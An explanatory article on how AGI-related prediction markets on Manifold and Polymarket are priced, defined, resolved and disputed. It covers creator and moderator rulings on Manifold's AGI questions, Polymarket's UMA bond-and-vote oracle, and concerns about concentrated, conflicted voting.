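# How AGI markets on Manifold and Polymarket are resolved and disputed

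## What an AGI market pays out on

On a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event, such as an election or the release of a new AI model. Two of the best-known sites, Manifold and Polymarket, have contracts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Traders bet on whether AGI will arrive before a given year, which company will build it first, and whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, will say it has built it. AGI has no agreed definition and no body that certifies its arrival, so every contract has its own written rules, called resolution criteria. Somebody has to apply those rules and declare a result, called the resolution, which determines which traders are paid.

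### Shares and prices

The simplest contract is binary, meaning it resolves YES or NO. A YES share pays 1 unit of the site's currency if the market resolves YES and 0 otherwise, and a NO share does the reverse. One of each is therefore always worth 1 in total, and the price of either is between 0 and 1.

In May 2026, for example, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* stood at 15%, so a YES share cost about Ṁ0.15 (Ṁ is mana, Manifold's play money). A trader who bought 100 shares paid about Ṁ15, or slightly more because each purchase raises the price. If the market resolves YES, the shares pay Ṁ100, a profit of Ṁ85. If it resolves NO, the trader loses the Ṁ15. To someone who puts the chance of YES at 25%, the shares are worth 0.25 × 100 = Ṁ25, an expected gain of Ṁ10. Someone who puts the chance at 5% would expect to gain by buying NO instead, since 100 NO shares cost about Ṁ85 and, on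 that view, are worth Ṁ95.

Roughgarden's Stanford lecture notes, *CS269I*, give the general rule. A trader who thinks YES has probability p buys YES when its price is below p and NO when its price is below 1 − p. This buying moves the price until traders as a group no longer see a bargain, which is why people read a YES price of 15 cents as a 15% chance.

But a chance of what? Manifold offers two answers in its FAQ. Near the top, the price is the probability that the underlying event will happen. Further down, a price of 75% means that traders see a 75% chance the market "will resolve YES". Polymarket, in its introductory guide, speaks only of the probability of the event. The wording about resolution is the exact one, because the share pays on the ruling and on nothing else. Writing A for "AGI arrives before the deadline", the chance a trader should care about is

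P(YES) = P(YES | A) × P(A) + P(YES | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the deadline, a 70% chance of being recognised by then by the person ruling if it does arrive, and a 2% chance of a mistaken YES if it does not. The probability of a YES resolution is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.156, so a trader who gives AGI a 20% chance would value a YES share at just under 16 cents. Now suppose the contract pays out if a company claims to have built AGI. The trader gives real AGI a 5% chance, and expects a claim in 60% of the cases where it exists and 10% of the cases where it does not. The probability of YES is then 0.03 + 0.095 = 0.125, and about three quarters of the share's value comes from cases where AGI does not exist. These numbers are invented, but every trader has to make some guess of this kind.

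A market's resolution can differ from what actually happened. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Mantic Monday*, describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russian forces would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The rules based the outcome on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, and the price had fallen towards zero. A few hours before resolution, the institute's map falsely showed the town as captured. Polymarket resolved YES, and traders who had correctly bet against the capture lost their money. The false advance then disappeared from the map, and the institute said that nobody had approved the change.

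That case involved a factual error, but an AGI market is more likely to run into trouble over the meaning of a word. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports a dispute of this kind. The contract asked whether Polymarket's own American platform would open by the end of 2025, and the stakes had passed $59 million. In November the company opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders split over whether that counted as going "live". The question went to a vote, even though everyone involved could find out what had happened. AGI is much harder to define than the opening of a website.

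### Play money and real money

Manifold, which Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded in December 2021, gives each new user 1,000 mana (Ṁ1,000). Users can buy more mana but cannot turn it into cash. Trades go first against other users' standing offers and then against an automated market maker, a pool of mana that sets a price by formula. The formula produces a percentage even when hardly anyone has traded. Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* showed 50% with ten traders and Ṁ291 of trading, too little trading to make that much of a forecast. The 2028 question showed 15% with 305 traders and about Ṁ150,000 of trading.

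Polymarket uses real money and has no such pool. It matches buyers with each other. When one person offers $0.60 for a YES share and another offers $0.40 for a NO share, the system turns the combined $1 into one share of each. The percentage shown is the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. If those offers are $0.34 and $0.40, the site shows 37%, though a buyer pays $0.40 and a seller gets $0.34. If the gap exceeds $0.10, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old in a quiet market.

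The Substack post *The Right to Ask a Question* (2026) rates Manifold as nearly as accurate as the real-money exchanges. Manifold also publishes its own calibration record, which compares past prices with how often the events happened. That record can include only questions that have ended, which for AGI are the ones with early deadlines.

The sites differ more in who writes the questions. Anyone on Manifold can post a question on any subject, including whether they will enjoy something, while Polymarket lists its own. Under Polymarket's *Suggesting Markets* guidelines, users may submit an idea on the chat service Discord, with the question, outcomes, rules and sources, or tag the company on X. When Alexander asked Polymarket why it would not let users create markets, the reasons he heard were regulation, fear that poorly written criteria would reflect badly on the company, and always having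 something more important to do. A Polymarket intern has since hinted that user-created markets would come next; *The Right to Ask a Question* gave that about a 15% chance by the end of 2026. One obstacle in the US is that an exchange is responsible for every contract it lists, including for whether someone could manipulate it.

The person who writes a Manifold question normally also resolves it and is "free to use their judgment", though moderators can step in. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If a proposal is challenged repeatedly, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the outcome. Polymarket also warns traders that the rules decide the outcome and the title only describes the question, which is an important distinction when the title mentions AGI.

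### What counts as AGI

AGI has no standard definition, so whoever writes a question about it has to choose what will settle the market. Question writers have mostly used a description of what the system can do, a company's announcement, or a named test or score.

Manifold's 2028 question relies on a description of AGI as a system that "can theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can", with abilities including reasoning, planning, abstract thought and fast learning. It is part of a series by the user RemNi that runs to 2048. The question resolves YES if someone creates such a system and publicly announces it before January 1, 2028. Almost all of this requires judgement, including whether the "human being" is an average adult or a specialist in each field, and whether "theoretically" allows for a system that keeps failing at one odd task. According to a comment on Manifold's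 *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, RemNi has deleted the account, so traders cannot ask for clarification and the moderators will have to decide.

A longer list of conditions helps less than one might hope. For the 2030 question with ten traders, Manifold shows four, and a system must meet them all:

- expert-level performance in at least five domains;
- learning new tasks from few or no examples;
- planning and carrying out work that lasts several days and has measurable value;
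- wide recognition as AGI by credible researchers or major labs, or else a match with OpenAI's own definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

A trader can count five domains but has to judge what "credible" and "widely" mean, and the last condition depends on the judgment of a field that has not agreed on a definition of AGI. The creator also promises to cancel the market and refund everyone if the answer is unclear at the deadline, but Manifold lets only moderators and staff cancel markets and tells creators not to rely on it.

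A contract on an announcement can be resolved without deciding what AGI is. Polymarket has run one on whether OpenAI will announce that it has created AGI. The crypto wallet Solflare lists a stricter version on its site, *When will any company achieve AGI?* It pays YES if any company, public or private, officially announces that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "near-AGI" or "toward AGI" do not qualify. Whoever rules on this contract must still decide whether a chief executive's remark in an interview is official, and whether "we have basically built AGI" is explicit enough.

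The drawback is that the claim need not be true. Under the Solflare rules, a tiny start-up seeking publicity could, on a plain reading, settle the contract with a press release. That would not settle the four-condition question on Manifold, whose creator wants independent verification rather than a company's own marketing. Solflare showed 64% for an announcement before 2029, while Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, with the same deadline, stood at 29% in April 2026. Even if the two prices come from different dates, one would expect a gap of that size when one contract requires AGI and the other requires only a company's claim to have it.

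A named test looks like a firmer criterion. Manifold's *AGI When?* pays out according to the year in which an AI first exists that can pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test", in which judges question a hidden human and a hidden machine and try hard to tell them apart. Traders bet on a year rather than on yes or no, and the average of their bets (2046 in May 2026) sets the countdown clock on Manifold's AI page. A minority of very late guesses can make that average years later, so it is not the same as the date by which traders give AGI even odds of arriving.

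The market's text leaves the details of the test to either of two outside sources, a question by Matthew Barnett on the forecasting site Metaculus or a wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In Barnett's version, at least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans in the trial, the AI passes if half the judges pick one of those humans as the most likely machine. Metaculus administrators must still decide whether the test was well designed and the published account credible. The Manifold market requires an AI *capable* of passing, so if nobody runs the test, someone will have to rule on how it would have gone.

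Resolving a market takes almost no judgement only when the criterion is a published number. Polymarket's contracts on which company has the best AI usually settle by rank on LMArena, a leaderboard that orders models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Anyone can look up the rank, but it is a very limited measure of general intelligence, and Alexander observes that it usually, but not always, agrees with common sense about which model is best. For now, the easier a criterion for an AGI question is to check, the less it seems to have to do with AGI.

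### Prices as AGI forecasts

These details matter to more than the traders, because people who write about AI timelines (estimates of when AGI will arrive) cite the prices as evidence. In 2025 a forecasting blogger tried to collect every prediction-market question on the subject and relied heavily on RemNi's series, which then showed 14% for AGI before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. The difference between the first and last figures gave a 43% chance of arrival from 2026 through 2028. The blogger treated the series as a cumulative distribution, a curve of the probability that AGI has arrived by each date, and thought its shape was about right. It roughly matched the blogger's own best guess, which was better than even odds of AGI between mid-2026 and the end of 2027.

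In the post, the blogger called RemNi's criteria fairly subjective but good enough, and closer to real AGI than those of the rival question on Metaculus, where forecasters pointed to mid-2030. The Metaculus question requires robotic skills as well as set scores on academic and coding tests, and the blogger doubted that AGI needs robotics. Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in 2025 at 27%, and Kalshi, another real-money exchange, put it at 24%. The blogger thought both figures likely overstated the chance of AGI actually arriving that year, since OpenAI might make the announcement as marketing.

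Rocket Drew, writing for the technology news site The Information, suggested that bets on AGI may hold clues to when people who follow AI closely expect it to arrive. As evidence he cited an 11% to 15% chance, on Kalshi and Polymarket, that OpenAI would announce AGI the following year, and Manifold's even odds on whether AGI would arrive before or after 2036. He didn't clearly separate the chance of a company announcement from the chance of a capability, so a reader could easily take the figures for two estimates of the same thing.

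Since the blogger used RemNi's series, its 2028 question has fallen from 47% to 15% (by May 2026) and its 2029 question from 57% to 29% (by April). In November 2025, between the two readings, a moderator tied the whole series to a different Manifold question about the year of AGI. If that question resolves NO for a given year and every year before it, RemNi's question for that year also resolves NO. Traders may have come to expect AGI later, but the ruling also changed what it takes for RemNi's questions to resolve YES, so the percentages alone aren't enough to tell how much of the fall is due to each.

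## Manifold: the question's author decides

A moderator had to rule on RemNi's series because RemNi had left the site. Normally a Manifold question's author manages it until it resolves, and much of that work happens in the comments long before the deadline.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?* drew about 1,700 traders. Its creator, firstuserhere, decided that any step OpenAI had reserved for the arrival of AGI would count as a hint, such as excluding a system from its licensing deal with Microsoft. One trader found this too loose and sold Ṁ919 of NO shares. Firstuserhere replied that an exclusion would count only if OpenAI's reason was that it considered the system AGI. The trader called the clarification perfect and bet Ṁ1,000 on NO.

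A creator's answers to traders' questions are most useful in the description, where later traders will see them. On Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, a trader asked whether "by" meant "before", and the creator said yes. An AI-written summary of the reply then appeared in the description, with the example that the answer for 2027 would be NO if AGI were released on July 1, 2027. The deadline was therefore a year earlier than it would be for someone who read "by 2027" as "by the end of 2027".

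Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, creators should clarify criteria that are too vague or that events have made unworkable, and they shouldn't exploit loopholes in their own markets. They may bet in their own markets, but there is a restriction on questions that only the creator or close friends can answer, such as whether the creator will eat pizza tonight. Those don't count towards Manifold's leagues unless the creator stays out of the trading, gives friends no inside advantage and can provide evidence. AGI questions don't fall under that rule, so each creator decides whether to bet. Firstuserhere promised not to, because judging a "hint" would be subjective.

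Trading stops when a market closes, but the creator can reopen it and set a later closing date. Otherwise the creator resolves it to YES, NO or, with a good reason, a percentage. If it resolves to 30%, a YES share pays Ṁ0.30 and a NO share pays Ṁ0.70.

### When moderators may step in

Manifold's moderators follow different rules for obvious and disputed answers. If the answer is obvious, a moderator may resolve the market when its creator is inactive, meaning they haven't bet, commented or opened a market in the past two weeks. If the creator is active, the moderator posts a reminder and waits a day.

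If the criteria seem to have been met but people disagree about what they mean, moderators should first try to get the creator to rule, even if it takes a couple of months. If the creator doesn't, three moderators can resolve the market, provided they all agree that one reading is much stronger than the others. If they can't agree, they cancel the market by resolving it N/A.

Moderators can correct a creator's ruling if it is a blatant mistake, which the rules define as one where everyone agrees that the resolution contradicts the criteria. They can comment on a ruling that is poor but defensible, but they must not change it. The first time a creator profits heavily from an ambiguous ruling, the creator gets a warning and the benefit of the doubt, unless the fraud is very obvious. After a repeat offence or a clear fraud, moderators correct the result, or cancel the market if there is no clear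 answer. They also report the creator for a possible fine or ban. Manifold's *Mod Powers* lists a ban that stops a user from creating, editing or resolving markets.

These rules give the creator of an AGI market a lot of freedom, because so many rulings on AGI are defensible. In February 2026, a trader on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* posted a *Nature* article arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. The market stood at 5% that month, so most traders disagreed. But if RemNi, the market's creator, had still been around and had resolved it YES because of that article, moderators would have had difficulty saying that everyone agreed the ruling was wrong.

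### The RemNi series

RemNi wrote the description in 2023 and knew it was unfinished. In early comments on the 2027 question, RemNi said that no existing list of criteria had seemed quite right, and promised to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means. If no suitable list turned up, RemNi would write one. RemNi later deleted the account without finishing the description. Manifold keeps a deleted user's markets, so about two dozen questions were left with the unfinished version.

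Around March 2025, the moderator dreev asked traders on Manifold's 2026 question whether the series should copy *AGI When?*, the Turing-test market behind the site's countdown clock. Someone asked whether anybody had contacted RemNi. Dreev had assumed RemNi was unreachable because the account had been deleted, but said it would be "awesome" if anyone could persuade RemNi to return.

Dreev argued that traders needed a market with a living owner who could answer questions. *AGI When?* was already the site's best-known AGI market, and its draft criteria could still be revised to better match what RemNi's traders had in mind. In the strict version of the test, judges with PhD-level expertise in AI question each candidate for at least two hours and compare it with humans who are PhD-level scientists or engineers. Dreev thought anything short of real AGI was unlikely to pass.

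Traders had several objections to the test:

- Judges who suspect a machine might reject many of the humans too.
- Experts keep learning the weak points of current models. They would fill the test with trick questions that catch an AI without showing whether it is generally intelligent, and that would be useless two years later.
- AI companies train their models not to deceive people, while the test rewards an AI for passing as human. One trader expected this to delay a YES by a year or two.

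Another trader had put money into RemNi's market because it did not seem to depend on a Turing test. Copying one in later would have changed the terms of that bet. A looser version of the test was also no longer very hard to pass. One trader cited a study in which participants picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human 73% of the time. Manifold users on *AGI When?* had dismissed that result as nowhere near a high-quality test, so they too were relying on a standard that nobody had fully written down.

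Many of the objectors preferred the "drop-in remote worker", former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea of an AI that could take over a remote job much as a new employee would. A trader called Dulaman thought this was also too weak, arguing that an AI could replace a programmer on one codebase without "learn[ing] quickly" or "learn[ing] from experience", both of which RemNi's description requires. DavidHiggs replied that people usually mean a system able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of all remote jobs, which would very likely have to keep learning. Dulaman agreed that a percentage was better, but worried that the question would then depend on how quickly companies adopted AI. DavidHiggs suggested counting what the AI could do, whether or not companies used it, but admitted that this would be harder to judge.

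A third view was that the description was clear enough and that RemNi's departure was no reason to change it. Dreev replied that nobody wanted to change anything, only to clarify phrases such as "learns quickly". I think the objector had the stronger argument, at least about the Turing test. A trader who reads "learn from experience" as a requirement is betting on something different from one waiting for a machine to pass as human.

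Dreev disclosed that he was also betting heavily on NO in these markets. He expected the remote-worker standard to be harder to meet than the Turing test, so it suited his bets better. He said he had an "ironic bias" towards the Turing test, because favouring it would protect him from accusations of self-interest. Disclosing his position was more honest than hiding it, but the position gave traders another reason to wonder whether he was choosing the definition on its merits.

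### The case against cancelling

Manifold's guidance allows moderators to cancel vague markets whose creators are inactive, so they could have cancelled the whole series and avoided the argument over definitions. One trader objected that moderators should avoid cancelling long-running markets (resolving them N/A) because it can take back profits years after someone earned them, and dreev agreed.

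The objection follows from how Manifold cancels a market. Traders get back what they spent, and anyone who sold at a profit loses that profit, even if this pushes their balance below zero. Suppose someone buys 100 YES shares for Ṁ10, sells them a year later for Ṁ40 and spends the money elsewhere. An N/A resolution in 2035 would take Ṁ30 from them, years after they left the market.

*Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* adds that cancellation can be very bad for people who trade across several markets. If two AGI questions have the same deadline but trade at 20% and 30%, a trader who expects them to resolve alike can buy 100 YES shares in the first for Ṁ20 and 100 NO shares in the second for Ṁ70. If they do resolve alike, one set of shares pays Ṁ100, for a profit of Ṁ10 whether the answer is YES or NO. If moderators cancel the first question, the trader gets Ṁ20 back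 but still holds the NO shares, which could lose Ṁ70. RemNi's series, with some two dozen linked deadlines, is an obvious place to trade like this.

In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, Dreev argues against N/A in general and calls it a last resort. When a creator has vanished, he would rather resolve the market to a fair estimate of the probability that the creator would have said YES. The market price is the natural estimate, but traders could manipulate it just before the ruling. He suggests using the price from before anyone knew the creator was gone, or letting a panel of moderators start from the price and adjust it. For a market on AGI in 2040, this would be a poor substitute for waiting to see what happens, but unlike N/A it would leave earlier trades in place.

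### What the moderators decided

Dreev had meanwhile opened his own Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, based on the remote-worker idea. In an early version of the description, he told people in capital letters not to trade yet because the definition was unfinished, but they traded anyway. He answered questions in a growing FAQ and told traders to ignore the automatic AI summaries underneath it.

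The FAQ excludes physical skills. An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a human worker doesn't count, though one that is slower but much cheaper might. Dreev later proposed requiring that anyone hiring for a remote job prefer the AI to almost any human worker. The only exceptions would be rare, very expensive stars and barely literate workers cheap enough to save the employer money. Legal, ethical and public-relations reasons for choosing a human would not count. He had not settled on this threshold, and also considered using the median college-educated native speaker in a rich country or one of the performance levels in a Google DeepMind paper.

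A user called Primer wanted Dreev to treat this market as a draft, cancel it once the criteria were settled and start again, perhaps with someone else in charge. Dreev thought a market certain to end in N/A would be worse, since cautious traders could wait. He defended betting in his own market on the grounds that defining and resolving questions is so hard that trust in the creator matters more than whether the creator has a stake. He promised to explain his reasoning, listen to objections and hand the final decision to someone else if necessary. One trader still sold their whole position, saying people shouldn't bet where there are judgement calls.

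Another moderator, Stralor, tied RemNi's series to this market on November 2, 2025. If this market resolves NO, that is enough to settle the series as NO. If it resolves YES, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty", so a YES in the series must satisfy both dreev's criteria and the moderators.

Dulaman's objection is much weaker under this arrangement, since the moderators can still decline to resolve YES for a remote worker that doesn't learn. But the ruling also narrows the original question. RemNi's description sets no limit on cost, so a system that could do any intellectual task, but only at many times a human's wage and a fraction of the speed, could satisfy it and still fail dreev's FAQ, in which case RemNi's question would resolve NO.

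The near deadlines have not tested this much. The 2026 question had fallen to 1.1% before it ended. The 2027 question, whose deadline is the end of December 2026, was at 5% in February 2026 and 3% in May. When traders discussed an earlier fall in its price, one suggested that people had noticed RemNi was gone and expected moderators to be more conservative. Others blamed fading excitement about new models.

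Even some AIs still cited learning as a shortcoming. In February, an account run by three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 posted on the 2027 question that they were not AGI. One reason they gave was that they lost their working memory whenever they ran out of room for text and had to reconstruct it from notes.

### Other ways to judge AGI

Primer suggested that dreev ask traders which year he personally would consider the year of AGI, and update them on his thinking. That would at least make clear whose opinion decides the market. Dreev refused because he would then have had to stop betting. The market would also become useless if he left.

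The Hendrycks market uses a score instead. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divide intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and score an AI against a well-educated adult. They gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 58%. The market requires a score above 95% from a system available to outside customers. One of the ten abilities is long-term memory storage, which the definition describes as the capability to continually learn new information. An AI that scored zero on it could reach only 90%, so the market includes a measurable version of Dulaman's requirement.

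Someone still has to score the model, because the definition specifies tasks for people to assess rather than a fixed automatic exam. The score must come from Hendrycks's team, or from a third party whose method is credibly comparable, within six months of the model's release. A model that nobody scores in time can't trigger a YES, however capable it is. In December 2025 Manifold showed a 12% chance of such a system before 2027 and 44% before 2030, but with only 11 traders, those figures are weak evidence.

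Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* leaves the definition to future users. Each January the creator is supposed to post a poll asking whether AGI existed in the previous year, and the first year to get more than 50% "Yes" wins. The creator reasons that nobody knows which definition people will eventually settle on, so the market should follow their usage. This avoids the problem of an outdated description, but traders can presumably vote in the poll that decides their own bets. Someone also has to run the poll every year. When the poll about 2024 was due, the creator was on hiatus, and another user offered to post one.

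A 2026 Manifold market, *AI singularity props*, uses an AI for the routine work. Traders type one command to ask what a criterion means and another to submit evidence that something has happened, which the AI checks against current sources. Traders who abuse the second command are blocked for a week. When someone asked what would count as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "announcing AGI", the AI answered that the company must explicitly claim in an official statement to have achieved AGI by its own definition. This approach is quick and fairly clear, but it makes the outcome depend on what xAI is willing to say. Manifold's moderators decide ambiguous cases for another item in the same market, a treaty restricting AI research.

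### Voting with your feet

Manifold's cofounder James Grugett has defended letting people write a question, trade on it and then judge it themselves. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he recalled that almost everyone thought the idea was crazy at first, including partners at the start-up investor Y Combinator, but he credited it with much of Manifold's success. The site had more than 130,000 user-created markets when he wrote, over 1,000 of them on AI safety. He said the system "largely works" even though some creators act in bad faith, and that traders who dislike a creator's ruling can stop betting in that person's markets.

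There is a good argument for letting creators resolve their own questions when those questions end quickly, because a creator who cheats on a question about next week's model release will attract fewer traders to the next one. It also avoids the work of checking every question in advance. In the debate at *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Harmful*, one participant pointed out that Metaculus moderators review every question before it opens, and many still turn out to be ambiguous. Another thought that Metaculus's long criteria made questions harder to write and understand.

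Traders have much less evidence for judging the creator of an AGI market. RemNi's last question runs to 2048, and a creator may make only one ruling on AGI that anyone cares about. Dreev invites traders to look at his other markets before deciding whether to trust him. That is sensible, but a record of fair rulings on short-term questions doesn't show that a creator will still be around in twenty years. Selling doesn't always protect traders either, because an N/A resolution can take back their profits long after they sold.

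Even a careful creator can abandon a market. Firstuserhere, who had stayed out of the trading and answered questions patiently, also deleted the account before the OpenAI market was due to end. One trader had been confident that firstuserhere cared about actual AGI and wouldn't pay out if OpenAI invoked the AGI clause just to escape its contract with Microsoft, but now had "no clue" how literally a moderator would read the question's wording. Someone else proposed that Manifold auction off markets that have lost their owner, but the highest bidder for an AGI market might well be the person with the most mana at stake.

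## Polymarket: a proposed outcome, a challenge and a token vote

Polymarket writes the rules of each market, and a system called UMA decides whether events have satisfied them, so resolution does not depend on one question writer staying around for years. UMA is an optimistic oracle, which means that it accepts a proposed answer as true unless someone puts up money to challenge it. Holders of UMA's token vote on disputed outcomes.

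Polymarket moved to UMA in 2022. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, writes that giving disputes to outsiders strengthened the company's argument that it was a decentralised offshore system beyond the reach of the American derivatives regulator. Polymarket's own staff resolve markets on its separate US platform, according to *Oracles*, part of the independent PolymarketGuide. The procedure below applies to the international platform.

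### From proposal to payout

Suppose a contract is on whether any company will announce that it has built AGI, and a chief executive says on a podcast that theirs has. Someone who thinks this is enough can propose YES and post the usual $750 bond. In the example in PolymarketGuide's *Proposal*, a correct proposer gets the bond back plus $2. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the whole bond.

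Polymarket's documentation still says anyone can propose an outcome, but the newer version of the oracle accepts proposals only from listed addresses. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that UMA approved this version in August 2025, with an initial list of 37 addresses belonging to employees of Polymarket, employees of Risk Labs (the organisation behind UMA) and users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. The list was meant to stop inexperienced users from proposing outcomes too early, which cost them their bonds and could delay a market by four days. Users not on the list can ask a listed proposer to act. PolymarketGuide's *Oracle Interface* explains that the older version remains open to all.

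Anyone can dispute a proposal within two hours by posting a bond the same size as the proposer's. If nobody does, the proposal normally stands, although Polymarket can hold it for longer. Polymarket's *Get resolution state*, a page for programmers, lists a status called "extended review" for proposals whose two hours have run out.

The first dispute opens a new round, with a new proposal and another two-hour window. According to Polymarket's notes on its code, this keeps an obviously wrong challenge from holding up the market. The first proposal still goes to UMA's voters, but only the new round counts towards the market's resolution. If someone disputes the second proposal as well, the token vote on that proposal decides the market.

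Before voting, people have 24 to 48 hours to post evidence and argue on Discord. Only holders who have staked their tokens (locked them up with UMA) can vote, and their votes count in proportion to the amount staked. The vote has two 24-hour stages. In the commit stage, voters submit their answers in scrambled form, so nobody can read or later change them. In the reveal stage, voters unscramble their answers. An answer wins if it gets at least 65% of all staked tokens, and if none does, the vote can roll over into a later round. Stakers who voted against the majority or didn't vote lose some of their stake to those who voted with it, a penalty UMA calls slashing. The process takes four to six days, after which Polymarket pays the winners.

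Voters can also answer that it is too early to say. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) counted 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. About 54% ended in "too early", 25% in Yes, 19% in No and 2% in "unknown". For a contract on an AGI announcement with years left to run, "too early" is the natural way to reject a YES proposal, because a later announcement could still satisfy the rules. The market would stay open, and another claim of AGI could lead to the same dispute.

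### When a challenge is worth its bond

A challenger who wins gets their own bond back plus a portion of the proposer's, according to UMA. Suppose that portion is half, or $375. If the challenger has a probability q of winning the vote, their expected profit is

375q − 750(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is above 2/3. Someone with no shares in the market should therefore leave a doubtful proposal alone unless they are fairly confident that voters will reject it.

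A trader who stands to lose money should challenge much more readily. Suppose someone has proposed YES just after the deadline, and a trader holds N NO shares that will be worthless if nobody objects. Winning now brings in N dollars as well, so the challenge is worthwhile if

q > 750 / (1,125 + N).

The trader may need to pay for two challenges, since the first only leads to a new proposal. If the new proposal is also YES and nobody else disputes it, the trader must post another $750. Assuming both votes go the same way, the condition becomes q > 1,500 / (2,250 + N).

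| NO shares held | Chance of winning needed, one bond | Chance of winning needed, two bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

A $750 bond deters pranks but not someone with a large losing position and even a weak argument. Traders will probably dispute almost any arguable YES proposal in an AGI market with a lot of money in it.

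A proposer, by contrast, stands to gain $2 and lose $750, so the reward alone justifies a proposal only if it has more than a 99.7% chance of surviving. Even a proposer who is right 95% of the time would lose about $36 per proposal on average, if every mistake cost the full bond. Hardly anyone will be 99.7% sure that a podcast remark counts as an official announcement of AGI, so a person who proposes YES is likely to have another reason, such as owning many YES shares or working for Polymarket.

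### Why voters are supposed to tell the truth

UMA pays its voters for agreeing with the majority rather than for being right, because nobody above them can check their answers. A voter who cares only about rewards should vote for whichever answer they expect to win, even if they think it is wrong.

The vote is meant to work because each voter expects the others to vote for the truth. The truth is often the most obvious Schelling point, an answer that people converge on without consulting each other. *SoK* (2025), a review of how decentralised prediction markets work, accepts that this often succeeds, but compares the vote to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges pick the face they think the other judges will pick. Voting this way does no harm when nobody doubts the result, as with most football matches, but when voters have to decide whether a new model is AGI, there may be several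 obvious answers or none.

After trading has begun, Polymarket may publish "additional context" that clarifies a market's rules. It tells voters to take these clarifications into account, and they must not change the fundamental intent of the question. A voter who expects the others to follow a clarification has good reason to follow it too, whether or not it is a fair reading of the original rules. This gives Polymarket a lot of influence over a decision that formally belongs to UMA. A clarification can be useful, since an early note on whether podcasts count would settle the matter before anyone had to vote. But a trader who bought shares under the other reading would be in much the same position as the Manifold traders after moderators tied their AGI question to someone else's definition.

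UMA also argues that dishonest voters should lose money, because they must wait a week to withdraw their stake. If holders of 65% of the staked tokens voted for a false outcome, UMA expects the token's price to fall sharply during that week, before they could sell.

How well this deters token holders depends on how much they can win elsewhere. In an invented example, a holder with $2 million in staked tokens expects a dishonest ruling to lower the token price by 5%. The ruling would cost the holder $100,000, which is worth losing to save a $300,000 bet. *SoK* adds that a successful attack could lower the token price and so make the next attack cheaper. The price also falls only if people notice that the vote was wrong, and a bad ruling on a vague question, such as whether something is AGI, might look like a reasonable difference of opinion.

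### Who holds the votes

A few wallets hold enough tokens to decide most disputes. *SoK* found that the top five controlled 45.6% of votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to pass any answer they agreed on. Bloomberg examined more than 6,400 addresses that had voted over three years and found that nine accounted for half of the total, according to BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*. Chepkova describes a Wall Street Journal analysis in which the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. One person can own several wallets, so even fewer people may be involved.

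Many UMA voters also bet on Polymarket. The Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts and found that at least one voter had a direct stake in about one in five disputes. In a random sample of 50 Polymarket predictions that had gone to a vote, Barron's (2026) found that 36 involved voters with live bets on the outcome, a much higher rate. The two analyses used different samples, and linking anonymous wallets to each other is difficult, so the true rate is hard to determine.

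Barron's found that these voters voted in line with their bets in all 36 cases. The pattern looks bad but doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who reads the rules as NO would naturally buy NO shares and then vote NO. Better evidence would be how often voters with bets disagree with voters who have none. DL News found that prominent members of one trading chat had made thousands of dollars on disputed markets and rarely lost. One of them denied any wrongdoing and said that members regularly disagreed about outcomes.

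Some voters defend voting on markets they have bet on. UMA.rocks, a group involved in the voting, removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets in which he had bets, and told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point about expertise, since traders have a reason to read the rules closely. But most UMA voters are anonymous, so traders can't question them as they could question Manifold's dreev, who bet under a known name on AGI markets he was helping to define.

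### Honest ambiguity or manipulation?

The best-known complaint about large holders concerns a 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's mineral deal before April. UMA's voters chose YES, although the two governments hadn't yet signed a deal. *SoK* uses this market to illustrate how voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once large holders have visibly backed a wrong answer. Sealed ballots don't prevent that, because large holders can still announce their votes.

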